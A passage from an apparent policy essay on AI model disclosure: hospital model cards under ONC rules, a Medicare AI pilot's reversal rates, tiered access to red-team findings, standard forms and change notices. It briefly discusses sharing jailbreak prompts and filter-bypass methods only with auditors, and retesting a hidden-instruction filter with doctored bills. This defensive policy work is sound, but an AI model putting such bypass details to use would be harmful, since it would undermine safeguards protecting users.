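But most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software. A committee might read a card once, before a tool affects thousands of patients, and that reading would add little to a count of how often clinicians open cards. This is a strong reply to ONC's argument, although Nonalgorithmic doesn't cite a count of how often those teams read the cards either.

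The cost of the requirement is also unclear. Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the health department expects to save $1.55 billion, but that figure is for the whole rule.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 items in their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. The rule had given large hospital groups and small clinics the same information. A large group could probably insist on these contract terms, but a small clinic would find it harder.

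Nonalgorithmic also advises hospitals to record how often their staff overrule a tool. In Texas, an AI system in a Medicare pilot approved 62% of requests for treatment, which rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI hadn't approved. A developer couldn't have put this reversal rate in a model card before launch, because it depended on the requests and the reviewers. The public learned of it only because Medicare kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to get them.

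### Objections to fuller disclosure

The most serious objection is that a detailed list of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that critics once made the same complaint about open-source software, which became safer because more people could find and fix its flaws. The comparison is imperfect, because developers can usually fix a software flaw completely, whereas a new filter may stop one jailbreak and miss the next. But Sidhpurwala and colleagues would share attack prompts, filter settings and methods of getting past safeguards only within trusted groups.

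A developer could do this with three levels of access.

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Assumptions of use, test results with their conditions, untested areas and a log of changes |
| Verified business customers, under a confidentiality agreement | Examples of failures, grading rules and more detail on requests that the filters tend to block |
| Independent auditors | Prompts that defeat the filters, full test records and the reasons for any redactions |

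The middle level would need real checks on who was applying. Otherwise, an attacker could get access as easily as the researchers who built the teddy-bear chatbots did.

The same levels would address much of the objection about trade secrets. Accountants' security audits already work similarly. A supplier can publish a short version of the report, called SOC 3, and keep the full SOC 2 report for customers. Most of what the bank needs isn't secret. A developer can disclose that it tested a model in two languages, with tools and with its filters on, without revealing how it trained the model. The objection is stronger for model maps, because a full list of training sources could help a rival or invite a copyright lawsuit.

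Boilerplate may be harder to prevent than leaks. Chae and colleagues cite research finding that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people. They reply that readers of model cards are more expert than ordinary consumers. ONC's experience weakens that reply, because clinicians are experts too and apparently didn't read the cards.

A standard form would make omissions easier to notice, because an empty box for "number of trials in Spanish" is more visible than a missing paragraph. A developer couldn't copy the answer from another model's card without making a false statement. The form could also require developers to explain how a customer can check each assumption about how the model will be used. Their lawyers would then probably leave out conditions such as "use with appropriate care".

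Cost is a fair concern for small firms, whether they develop models or build on them. Chae and colleagues' template has nine numbered sections and dozens of boxes, which would be a burden for a three-person team releasing a free model. Lawmakers could limit the full form to large developers, as California does with parts of its law. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest generating most of the document automatically from the records a company keeps while building and releasing a system.

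For small customers, a good form should save money. Suppose 1,000 software firms each spend two days finding out how well a model follows instructions in Spanish. That is 2,000 days of work on a question the developer could answer once for all of them. The firms would still have to test their own products, but could focus on what only they can test, such as their prompts and databases. The EU could add the new items to Annex XII, the list of information developers must already give these firms, because the AI Act lets the Commission amend that list as technology develops.

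The form would soon be out of date unless developers sent notices of changes, and for these they could follow the rule for chemical suppliers. When a result or assumption no longer held, the developer would write to every business that had used the model in the previous 12 months. If it had to change a filter urgently to stop an attack, it could make the change first and tell customers the same day.

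Businesses might ignore these notices if they received too many, so a developer could send one only when a line on the form changed, and name that line. If the filter for hidden instructions changed, the bank's software firm would then know to repeat its test with the doctored bills and payment references, and could skip the other four.
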